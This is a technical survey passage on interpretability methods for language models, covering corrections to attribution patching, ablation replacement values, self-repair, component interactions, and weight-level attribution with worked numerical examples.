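The one-step correction works better for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patch a head's output, so anything that could make the metric respond nonlinearly comes after the patch. The correction reduced the median error from 4.1 to 1.1 per cent in Pythia-410M and from 5.4 to 0.5 per cent in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

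The amount of computation the correction needs is less clear than its accuracy. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head in their comparisons, but elsewhere they describe computing a single Hessian-vector product for all components and reading each component's correction from its own coordinates. The two procedures give different answers. Suppose M = a · b, with a = b = 1, and the patches set both to 0. Removing a alone changes M by −1, which the gradient predicts exactly, so the right correction for a is 0. A single product with both patches gives a correction of +0.5 for a, because it includes half of the interaction between a and b. The corrected estimate for a is then −0.5, which is its share of the change from removing both.

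Such interactions can be much larger than the curvature of interest. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on the names task in Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads. For the median head, the combined size of its interactions with the other heads was 77 times its own curvature. Computing a separate product for every component avoids the mixing but loses the computational savings that made a gradient method attractive.

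### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps attribution patching's two forward passes and one backward pass but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique works backwards through the model, dividing the output among the inputs of each layer by a rule specific to that kind of layer. For normalisation layers, the method treats the scaling factor as a constant, and for attention, it treats the attention weights as constants. Many models use the activation function GELU, which multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, and the method treats this factor as a constant too.

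The same idea can be applied to tanh by writing tanh(a) as a times tanh(a)/a and holding the second factor at its value for a = 2, which is 0.482. For a patch from 2 to 0, the estimate is −0.964, which is exact. For a patch from 2 to 1, the estimate is −0.482, while the true effect is −0.202 and the gradient's estimate is −0.071. This rule is exact for complete removal but can be far from the true effect for smaller changes.

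Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs of prompts for the names task in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Correlation doesn't measure whether the estimates have the right scale, so a method that doubled every effect would score as high as one with no error.

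Because RelP treats attention weights as constants, it leaves out any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends. For the saturated head in the previous section, it would estimate zero effect through the attention score. Sundararajan and colleagues object more generally that relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function in different ways. The 0.482 above, for example, depends on a decision to write tanh(a) as a product. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues accept that users must choose suitable rules for each model.

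### Learning from a few exact measurements

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, patches some components exactly and uses the errors found there to adjust the estimates for components it doesn't patch exactly. It does not model the curvature. This approach can work because, as described at the end of the previous section, errors tend to share a sign within a prompt and to recur across prompts.

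On a single prompt, the method runs 256 exact patches per layer. It first sorts the neurons by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups, and patches eight neurons from each. It adds the median error of these 64 to every estimate it will not check. The other 192 patches go to the neurons with the largest estimates.

The median matters because a few errors are very large. Suppose five unchecked estimates have errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −2, for a total absolute error of 2.4. Adding the median, 0.1, to every estimate reduces the total to 2.1, whereas adding the mean, −0.32, raises it to 3.36. The sample must also be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median from the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift increased the error in eight of nine settings.

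They compared Guided-AP with spending the same running time on patching the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, it lowered the average error by 17 per cent on names, 26 per cent on factual recall and 20 per cent on subject–verb agreement. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover 1 per cent of a layer's neurons, the reductions were 14 to 18 per cent. The errors were small to begin with, however. A further test on 30 Gemma prompts for the names task gives the absolute scale, with the error as a percentage of the summed size of all measured effects:

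| Method | Error (%) | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47 | 0.3 |
| Patch the largest estimates | 1.29 | 2.6 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95 | 2.7 |
| One-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 1.32 | 18.7 |
| Five-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 1.31 | 169 |
| Isolated integrated gradients for 256 neurons, 8 points | 1.31 | 147 |
| Patch all 14,336 neurons | 0 | 125 |

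Guided-AP and simply patching the neurons with the largest estimates both found nearly all of the ten most influential neurons, so the correction adds little for someone who only wants a shortlist. It is more useful when accurate values are needed for the thousands of lower-ranked neurons.

Correcting 256 neurons with five Hessian steps took longer than patching every neuron in the layer. The error column is a less fair comparison than the timings, because the derivative methods left the other 14,080 estimates uncorrected. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches. Part of this gap comes from the implementation, which ran the patches in batches and the products one at a time. Even so, correcting estimates of isolated effects is only useful if it is faster than measuring those effects directly, and in these tests the Hessian correction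 often wasn't faster.

Guided-AP can also correct a component's average effect over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 exact patches on 50 calibration prompts and calculated the average error for each head they measured. They then added these averages to the estimates for 100 new prompts, on which they ran no patches. On factual recall, the error of the average effects fell by 75 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 79 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, although the calibration covered only 13 to 18 per cent of the heads. Using the same 1,600 measurements directly as the average effects gave 6 to 15 times more error.

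On the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raised the error by 52 per cent. A correction helps a component only if it has the same sign as the component's true average error and is less than twice as large. The calibration favoured prompts on which a head's estimate was large, and errors on those prompts may not be typical. The correction had no established benefit on subject–verb agreement in either model. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues projected that it would have to be used on about 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the time calibration took. For shorter analyses, they found it better to use that time for patching.

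### Accurate for what purpose?

GIM softens the attention weights during backpropagation. In Zhang and Wang's comparison, it was less accurate than uncorrected attribution patching for the five most influential heads on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the names task in GPT-2, its error was 54.7 per cent, compared with 18.1 per cent for uncorrected patching. In a smaller test on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM instead reduced the error for heads from 4.4 to 2.6 per cent. The two tests summarise error differently, so GIM may help with typical heads but distort the scores of the most influential ones.

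*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) presents GIM as an estimate of what happens when several interacting components change together. GIM deliberately gives credit to redundant attention scores, and a test against single patches counts that credit as error, so error on that test doesn't make GIM a failure. The paper instead evaluates GIM on circuit faithfulness, by keeping the highest-scoring connections and checking how much of the model's behaviour survives. It reports the best results on a public benchmark for that task.

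More accurate estimates of single-patch effects can also improve circuits, but a method can improve either one without improving the other. On the same benchmark, Zhang and Wang's five-step correction beat both attribution patching and all-at-once integrated gradients in five of six settings. The exception was the names task in Gemma-2-2B, where integrated gradients scored 3.29 on the main faithfulness measure, compared with 2.15 for the five-step correction (higher is better).

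Guided-AP, RelP and the Hessian correction all estimate the effect of patching one component while the others respond as they normally would, but not the effect of changing several components at once. Even a quadratic approximation of that joint effect needs an interaction term for every pair of components, and Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776 pairs of heads. Zhang and Wang leave these terms out, and they note that better estimates do not by themselves show that a circuit is complete or free of unnecessary parts.

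## Why is even a measured effect not the same as a contribution?

Patching a component exactly leaves no approximation error, but the measured effect can still depend heavily on how the investigator patches it. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured one attention head in GPT-2 Small in two ways on the two-person names task. Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) helps write the right name to the output. Restoring its clean activation in the contrasting run raised the logit difference by 2.58, but overwriting that activation in the clean run lowered it by only 0.29. Both figures are averages of exact measurements over 1,000 prompt pairs.

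An intervention measures only how the output changes when a particular value replaces the head's own and the rest of the network responds to the replacement, so neither figure is simply what the head adds when the model runs normally.

### The replacement value

Ablation replaces an activation with another value, and the choice of value determines what gets removed. Setting the activation to zero removes everything, including any part that is the same on every input. Replacing it with its average removes only its deviation from that average. Resampling, which copies the activation from a run on another input, replaces whatever was specific to the original input with its counterpart from the other run.

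*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how much a measured effect can differ from a contribution. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two lettered options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons for their effect when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin between the right and wrong letters by 27 per cent, and by 24 per cent on ten new questions, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no measurable effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, or with their average values, changed the margin by about 1 per cent at most. This weakens what would normally count as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

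The reason is that these neurons hardly vary. Their activations had a median size of 2.53 and typically differed by only 0.12 from their average on the other questions, so setting them to zero changes them about 20 times as much as changing the question does. The model depends on this nearly constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carries information specific to Paris. The signal can't simply be a fixed push towards one letter, because that would help when the letter was right and hurt when it was wrong. More likely, later layers need the signal to work properly.

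The 27 per cent figure is useful to someone who plans to delete the neurons, but the figure near zero is more informative about why the model chose Paris over Stockholm. The experiment is small, but one clear case is enough to show that a group of neurons may not carry the relevant information even if ablating it has a large effect, ablating random neurons has no detectable effect, and the result transfers to new questions.

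Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacement values on a common scale. They take two prompts with opposite answers, on which a component has activations a and a′, with midpoint m. Replacing a with a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 moves it to the midpoint between its values on the two prompts, and −1 replaces it with its value on the other prompt. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which goes past the swap at −1. If the two activations are 11 and 9, zeroing gives a dose of −10, even though the activations still differ by 2.

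Mean ablation can overshoot too. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 2 and its activations on one pair are 2.6 and 2.4, replacing 2.6 with the average gives a dose of −5. An investigator who applies one procedure to a whole dataset therefore gives different prompts different doses without choosing any of them.

The measured effect also depends on how researchers construct the contrasting run. To study factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda either added random noise to the subject of the prompt or swapped the subject for a similar one. They then restored the clean outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, a pattern that earlier researchers had taken as a sign of where the model retrieves facts. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects, depending on the exact set-up, and was not prominent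 when subjects were swapped.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms by giving it inputs unlike any it normally receives. On the names task, noise made an early head that detects repeated names appear harmful, although previous work had found it helpful. Their evidence for this explanation is tentative, and in some arithmetic tasks exchanging tokens, not noise, produced the sharper peak.

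The choice of output metric can hide components too. If corruption has reduced the probability of the right answer to 0.01, restoring a component that works against that answer can lower the probability by at most another 0.01, whereas the logit difference has no lower limit. When Zhang and Nanda exchanged tokens on the names task, they detected both heads that work against the right name using the logit difference, but only one using probability.

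### Compensation by later components

A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's logit, without counting anything later components do with it. Its total effect includes those later responses. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the component's direct effect.

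If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, replacing its output with one from unrelated text removes that 0.5. If the logit then falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Earlier work had found compensation in narrower settings. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of Chinchilla 7B on factual prompts and named the compensation they saw the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda replaced individual heads and used ordinary text from the training data of the Pythia models. In models from several families, including Llama-7B, many heads in the later layers had total effects smaller than their direct effects. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the original direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. A fixed correction, such as adding back 70 per cent, would therefore not recover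 the direct effect from an ablation.

Some of the compensation requires no other head or neuron to change. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, which changes the factor to a smaller S′ and enlarges all the remaining contributions. If nothing else changes, the answer's logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE,

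where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2 per cent change in scale has offset more than half of the loss, because it applies to the whole logit.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that, in many layers, this rescaling makes up for an average of around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They counted only the tokens on which a head had its largest direct effects and capped each percentage between 0 and 100, so they treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. The result again depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scaling factor fell on 100 per cent of these top tokens with zero ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 91 per cent with resampling.

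Compensation can also come from a later component that was counteracting the ablated one. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to that head's output by subtracting 0.7. When the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found neurons of this kind in the last MLP layer, and a few of them often accounted for much of the layer's compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases they examined. The neurons involved differ between prompts, so there is no fixed set to hold constant during an ablation.

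"Self-repair" suggests that something switches on when a component fails, but the neuron in this example only stops doing what it did before. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works this way. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the verdict. They then gave these neurons a series of doses and measured how much other units contributed to the verdict at each one. A unit that switches on after a loss should stay flat up to some point and then rise. A unit that was already responding to the neurons should change in proportion to the dose, following

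E(λ) = own + γλ.

Of the 81 downstream units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which means they counteract the signal from the main neurons, and do so less as it weakens. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses between them, with R² from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these units, though many smooth curves would also pass a test at points between the fitted ones. The study covers mainly one task, and its units all have output weights that favour or suppress words about truth and falsity. The straight line can also describe units that look dormant. If own is 0.7 and γ is −0.7, the unit contributes nothing in the intact model, where λ is 1, and 0.7 when λ is 0. An investigator who compared only the intact model with one ablation would see what looks like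 a backup unit switching on.

Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the change in contributions that Ahmad and colleagues checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's figure suggests. The two results are compatible, because replacing a neuron's activation with its value on the opposite statement doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm.

Rushing and Nanda think imperfect self-repair is often tolerable for circuit discovery. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an important one can lose a good part of its measured effect and still stand out. That argument doesn't apply to components near the cut-off, or to those whose loss the network almost fully compensates for.

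### Finding the backups

The best-documented case of nearly complete compensation is the names task. Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small in 2022. They identified three "name mover" heads that help write the right name to the output, and found eight backups only by removing the name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues repeated the removal in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

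Scores from the intact model can miss such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing. For example, in min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1, removing b changes the output only if a is also removed.

Their method, CoAx, therefore measures each component's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set S. The score for a component u is

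comp(u) = E(effect of removing u after S) − E(effect of removing u alone).

E is a weighted average of the squared changes in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. A head that is important in both conditions gets a score near zero, because the subtraction removes the importance it already had.

With the three name movers as S, CoAx scored a randomly chosen backup higher than a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.941, where guessing gives 0.5). The best score from the intact model, based on AtP*, reached 0.665. Measuring effects only after the removal, without subtracting those measured before it, gave 0.758. Gong and colleagues also tried 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage and changed the output by a similar amount. The average AUC for these sets was 0.40, so CoAx's scores reflect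 a relationship with the name movers in particular and not just the effects of damage.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the heads CoAx selected compensate for the loss of the name movers. They removed the name movers and held CoAx's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. When they held eight random heads fixed instead, it fell by a further 0.27, with wide variation, and when they held the eight documented backups fixed, it fell by a further 0.57. The smaller drop for the documented backups than for CoAx's heads suggests that the documented list leaves out some of the heads that compensate.

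The evidence from other tasks is weaker. CoAx scores agreed in rank with independently measured compensation in 11 of 12 tests, which covered four kinds of mechanism, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs an investigator to choose S, so it finds backups for a mechanism somebody already knows about.

Results from Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the eight "backup" heads behave in different ways. Wang and colleagues had described four of the eight as behaving like name movers. For three of those four, removing the name movers left the total effect almost unchanged. Other heads on the list did behave like backups. The effect of one rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from hurting the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight by their direct effects after the removal, and a head can have a large direct effect even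 if its total effect has not grown.

### Effects that do not add up

Compensation is one form of interaction. If Δ is the fall in the metric after an ablation, the interaction between components i and j is

I(i, j) = Δ(i and j together) − Δ(i) − Δ(j).

With a = b = 1 and zero ablation, three small functions give three different results:

| Output | Remove a | Remove b | Remove both | Interaction |
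|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| a · b | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Adding up the single effects works only for the first function. It misses the redundancy in the second and counts the same loss twice in the third. The names circuit also contains the third pattern. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, and later "S-inhibition" heads use this information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that supplies it with this information. Once either head in a pair is removed, removing the other has less effect.

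Interactions also explain the two figures for head 9.9. Overwriting the head in the clean run tests it while the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt. Restoring it in the contrasting run tests it while the rest is processing the other prompt. The difference, 0.29 − 2.58 = −2.28 before rounding, is the interaction between the change in the head and the change in everything that bypasses it. For a smooth metric, this equals

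δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where δ_M is the change in the head's output, δ_B the change in the rest of the residual stream at that point, and H̄ an average of the metric's second derivatives. These are the same kind of derivatives that cause a gradient's approximation error, but here they describe a real difference between two exact measurements.

Because the formula multiplies the two changes, the disagreement depends on how much the prompts differ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by both procedures. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. On the names task, the correlation was 0.919 when they swapped the two names and 0.509 when the contrasting prompt repeated no name. With that last type of prompt, the correlation in GPT-2 Medium was 0.15.

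Each of the two procedures misses something, so neither can be called the correct one. Overwriting heads in the clean run pushed head 9.9 from first place to twelfth. Restoring them in the contrasting run gave almost no credit to the heads that detect repeated names, because the heads that receive their output lacked the other inputs they need. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting this interaction between heads as a finding in its own right.

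Ablating two large groups of heads together can have a smaller effect than ablating one of them alone. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the 26 heads in the names circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. If these effects simply added, ablating all 144 heads would lower it by about 6.2, but it fell by only 3.68. With the circuit gone, the remaining heads push the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them too raises the logit difference.

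The best-known way of dividing a joint effect among interacting components is the Shapley value, the earlier rule of averaging over all possible orders. If v(T) is the output with only the components in T active, component i among n receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T with i) − v(T) ],

where the sum runs over every set T that does not contain i. The first factor is the share of orders in which exactly the members of T come before i.

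Suppose a behaviour needs component c and at least one of p and b. If the components are added one at a time, c completes the behaviour in two-thirds of the possible orders, so it receives 2/3, while p and b receive 1/6 each. These values add up to 1 and give p and b some credit, which single ablations do not. But they don't show that removing p and b together is just as damaging as removing c. One number per component cannot represent all the interactions, even if the total is divided fairly.

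Exact Shapley values also require the model's output for every subset. That takes 4,096 runs for 12 neurons, which Yavuz carried out for each group in the study, and about 2 × 10⁴³ runs for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. Researchers can estimate the average from a sample of orders, but many of the states in that average have most of the model missing, which never happens in ordinary use.

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduces a more practical method, COAR. It ablates many random sets of components, records the output each time, and fits a linear regression that predicts the output based on which components remain. Each component's coefficient is its score. This score estimates what the component adds when a small random part of the model is missing, whereas a single ablation measures what it adds when everything else is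 present.

The difference is large in practice. When Shah and colleagues ablated a random 5 per cent of an image classifier's components, COAR's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up exactly measured single-component effects. They also divided GPT-2 into 64,512 rows of weights and fitted the scores to 200,000 ablations, each of 2.5 per cent of the rows. On children's stories, the correlation for new ablations of the same size was 0.85. For Phi-2, a larger language model answering yes/no questions about short texts, it was 0.66.

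Additive scores can predict the effect of random damage fairly well despite the interactions between components, but that doesn't show that they predict the effect of removing a mechanism together with its backups. Randomly ablating 2.5 per cent of components removes both members of a given pair only about once in 1,600 times, so redundancy between two particular components has little influence on either fitting or testing the scores. Additivity also varies between deliberately chosen groups. The effects of Yavuz's 12 nearly constant neurons added up almost perfectly, while in groups chosen for two-step questions, removing several neurons together usually had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

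### Routes that only the intervention opens

An intervention can also change the output through a route that the model doesn't use on either prompt. The best-known example comes from subspace patching, which replaces only part of an activation, such as its coordinate along one direction. Researchers use it when they think a direction, rather than a whole neuron or head, represents a concept.

A model might compute three internal numbers, p, q and r, and output y = p + 2r. On the clean prompt, p = 1, q = 1 and r = 0, so y = 1. On the contrasting prompt, p = −1, q = −1 and r = 0, so y = −1. The output differs between the prompts only because p differs. The number q carries the same information as p, but no later step uses it. Changing r would change the output, but r is 0 on both prompts.

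Now consider a patch along the direction that weights q and r equally. The average of q and r is 0.5 on the clean prompt and −0.5 on the contrasting one, so the patch lowers both numbers by 1. This sets r to −1 and y to 1 − 2 = −1, which reproduces the full change in the output without changing p. The patch uses the information in q to change r, but the model has no such connection. A search for the direction with the largest patching effect could easily select one like this.

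Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition is too broad, because explanations that most researchers would accept can also meet it. They attributed the illusions reported in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Ahmad and colleagues still describe the claim as contested.

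The disagreement is about when such a case counts as a false explanation, not about the arithmetic of the example. Real networks often spread a representation over many neurons, so a direction may well include some that have no effect on later layers without being misleading as a whole. In the example, patching q and r separately exposes the problem. Patching q alone has no effect because nothing downstream uses it, and patching r alone has no effect because its value is the same on both prompts. The separation is harder in a real model, since later layers may respond weakly to almost every direction and the dormant part may be active on prompts that nobody has tested.

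## What counts as a part when influence is assigned to parameters?

Deleting a weight removes it from every run of the model, while ablating an activation removes it from only one. Anyone who wants to prune or edit a model therefore has to decide what to delete. Individual entries of the weight matrices are often a poor choice, because a model can store the same computation in many different sets of entries. Some researchers instead train substitute parts that imitate sections of the model, and others split the weights into learned pieces.

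### Scores for single weights

Deleting a weight w means setting it to zero. The first-order estimate of the effect is attribution patching with a weight in place of an activation:

−w · ∂M/∂w.

Researchers call this gradient times weight and often leave out the minus sign. Zero is the usual reference value, but others are possible. Arora and colleagues, for example, restore fine-tuned weights to their values before fine-tuning.

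Because the model uses a weight at many token positions, the weight's gradient sums its influence over all of them. Suppose a weight of 2 multiplies an input of 1 at two positions. Raising the product by one unit at the first position raises the metric by 3, and doing so at the second lowers it by 3. The gradient is 3 − 3 = 0, so the score is 0. This score correctly predicts that deleting the weight leaves the metric unchanged, but only because the weight's contributions of +6 at the first position and −6 at the second cancel.

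Gradient times weight fails more generally when the metric is the loss a model was trained to minimise. As with the KL divergence in attribution patching, the gradients are close to zero near the minimum, and so is every score. In 1989, LeCun, Denker and Solla proposed a pruning method called Optimal Brain Damage, which uses the next term of the Taylor expansion instead:

½ · h · w²,

where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to w. The method deletes the weights with the lowest scores and then retrains the network. It assumes that training has converged, and it ignores higher-order terms and interactions between weights.

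Ignoring interactions between weights can cause large errors. Suppose an output is the sum of 100 weights of 0.01, each multiplied by an input of 1, and the loss is half the squared distance between the output and a target of 1. Deleting one weight lowers the output to 0.99 and raises the loss by 0.00005, exactly as the formula predicts. The 100 scores add up to 0.005, but deleting all 100 weights raises the loss by 0.5, 100 times as much. The sum of the scores can also be too high. If two weights of 1 and −1 cancel and the target is 0, deleting either one raises the loss by 0.5, but deleting both leaves it unchanged.

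### Coordinates inside an attention head

Influence scores for weights have another problem, which would remain even if every estimate were exact. Consider an attention head whose queries and keys have only two coordinates. Each token enters the head as the number 1, and the query weights and key weights are both (1, 0). The attention score is their dot product, 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. If this attention score is the metric, the gradient for each query weight is the matching key weight. Multiplying each query weight by its gradient gives influence scores of 1 and 0.

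Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns each into (0.71, 0.71). The dot product is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the head computes the same function as before, but the influence scores are now 0.5 and 0.5.

The gradient is correct in both cases, since deleting the first query weight lowers the attention score by 1 in the original head and by 0.5 in the rotated one. The entries are different parts in the two versions, and nothing in the head's behaviour favours either version. Other changes of coordinates give stranger results. With query weights (3, −2) and key weights (1, 1), the dot product is still 1, but the influence scores are 3 and −2.

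The total is 1 in every version. More generally, the sum of gradient times weight over all of a head's query weights depends only on the product of the query and key matrices, which a change of coordinates does not alter. Nor does it alter the effect of deleting the whole query matrix. Because the product stays the same, *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) treats it as the observable property of a head, and compares this to physical theories that have fewer observables than parameters.

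Under Optimal Brain Damage, even the total score changes when the head is rotated. If the loss is half the squared difference between the attention score and 1, the query weights' second-order scores are 0.5 and 0 in the original head and 0.125 each in the rotated one. The total falls from 0.5 to 0.25 because the rotation moves half of the effect into the interaction between the two weights, which the method ignores.

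*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes which changes to an attention layer's weights leave its function unchanged. In the basic design, any invertible change to a head's query coordinates cancels if the keys undergo the matching inverse change. The value and output matrices can be changed together in the same way. For almost all weights, these changes and reordering the heads are the only ones that preserve the layer's function.

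Most current models allow fewer changes of query and key coordinates because they use rotary position encoding (RoPE). RoPE groups these coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. This puts a rotation between the query and key matrices that depends on the distance between tokens. A change of coordinates cancels only if applying it before or after that rotation gives the same result. Within each pair, the only changes that meet this condition are a rotation and a uniform scaling.

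The 45-degree rotation in the example is still allowed, because a head of width two has only one pair. The version with (3, −2) and (1, 1) is not allowed. For two tokens at the same position, the allowed changes can produce any two influence scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.

In a head of width 128, RoPE reduces the number of free choices in the query and key weights from 16,384 to 128. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) also accounts for grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and therefore must also share coordinates. For a layer with 32 such heads in 8 groups, its formulas give 1,024 free choices, compared with 524,288 in the basic design.

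RoPE doesn't affect the value and output matrices, so their shared coordinates can still be changed freely without changing the model's output. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for storing models at lower numerical precision, searches for rotations of the value coordinates that suppress unusually large numbers. It doesn't rotate the queries and keys because RoPE allows too few rotations there to help. Two copies of a model that differ only by a rotation of the value coordinates could therefore behave identically before rounding, while the entries of their value matrices have different influence scores.

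There is a stronger case for counting MLP neurons as parts. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron's value separately, so rotating the values beforehand would generally change the result. This makes each neuron a distinct part of the architecture, whether or not it has a single recognisable role.

### One function, two factorisations

Even when the parts are the same, relevance propagation can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. A method that does this lacks what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP, a version designed for transformers, lacks this property.

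When a model multiplies two computed quantities, AttnLRP divides the credit equally between them. The proof uses the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. A network can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first:

| Score | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, computing (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, computing x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Fall in output when the input is set to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

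In the left-hand grouping, x₃ gets half the credit at the first split, and x₁ and x₂ share the other half. The other grouping swaps the scores of x₁ and x₃. In the rotated head, the two sets of scores belonged to different weights, so they did not have to match. Here both networks have the same three inputs, so the difference in scores comes entirely from the rule. The same argument applies to GIM, which also halves the gradient at every product.

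You et al. confirmed the effect in small image classifiers that use attention without a softmax. Such a network can multiply the queries, keys and values in either order, and the influence scores from the two orders were not fully correlated. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax sits between the two multiplications and fixes their order, so the experiment doesn't show how much the flaw matters in a language model.

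An older alternative to AttnLRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the credit through the values. In a BERT model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of reviews, this older rule agreed better than AttnLRP with the effects of removing inputs one at a time, but AttnLRP did better on tests that remove or insert many inputs in order of their scores.

### Parts from a substitute network

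Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate an MLP using many more units, called features, most of which are zero on any given token. Each feature is meant to correspond to one recognisable concept.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps approximate the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Training penalises approximation errors and rewards using few features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. The largest for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

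The transcoder only approximates the MLPs' outputs. Its average reconstruction error, normalised for the size of the outputs, was about 11.5 per cent in the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent in Haiku. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the transcoder, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, they used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

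To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a version of the substitute for that one prompt. They fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values in the original run. At each layer and token, they add back the exact difference between the MLP's real output and the imitation. The result is an attribution graph, in which each connection has the strength

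activation of the source feature × weight from source to target.

A feature's input is the sum of the contributions from its incoming connections. For example, two features with activations of 2 and 1, connected to a third by weights of 0.5 and −0.3, contribute 1.0 and −0.3 to its input. If an error term contributes another 0.4, the input is 1.1.

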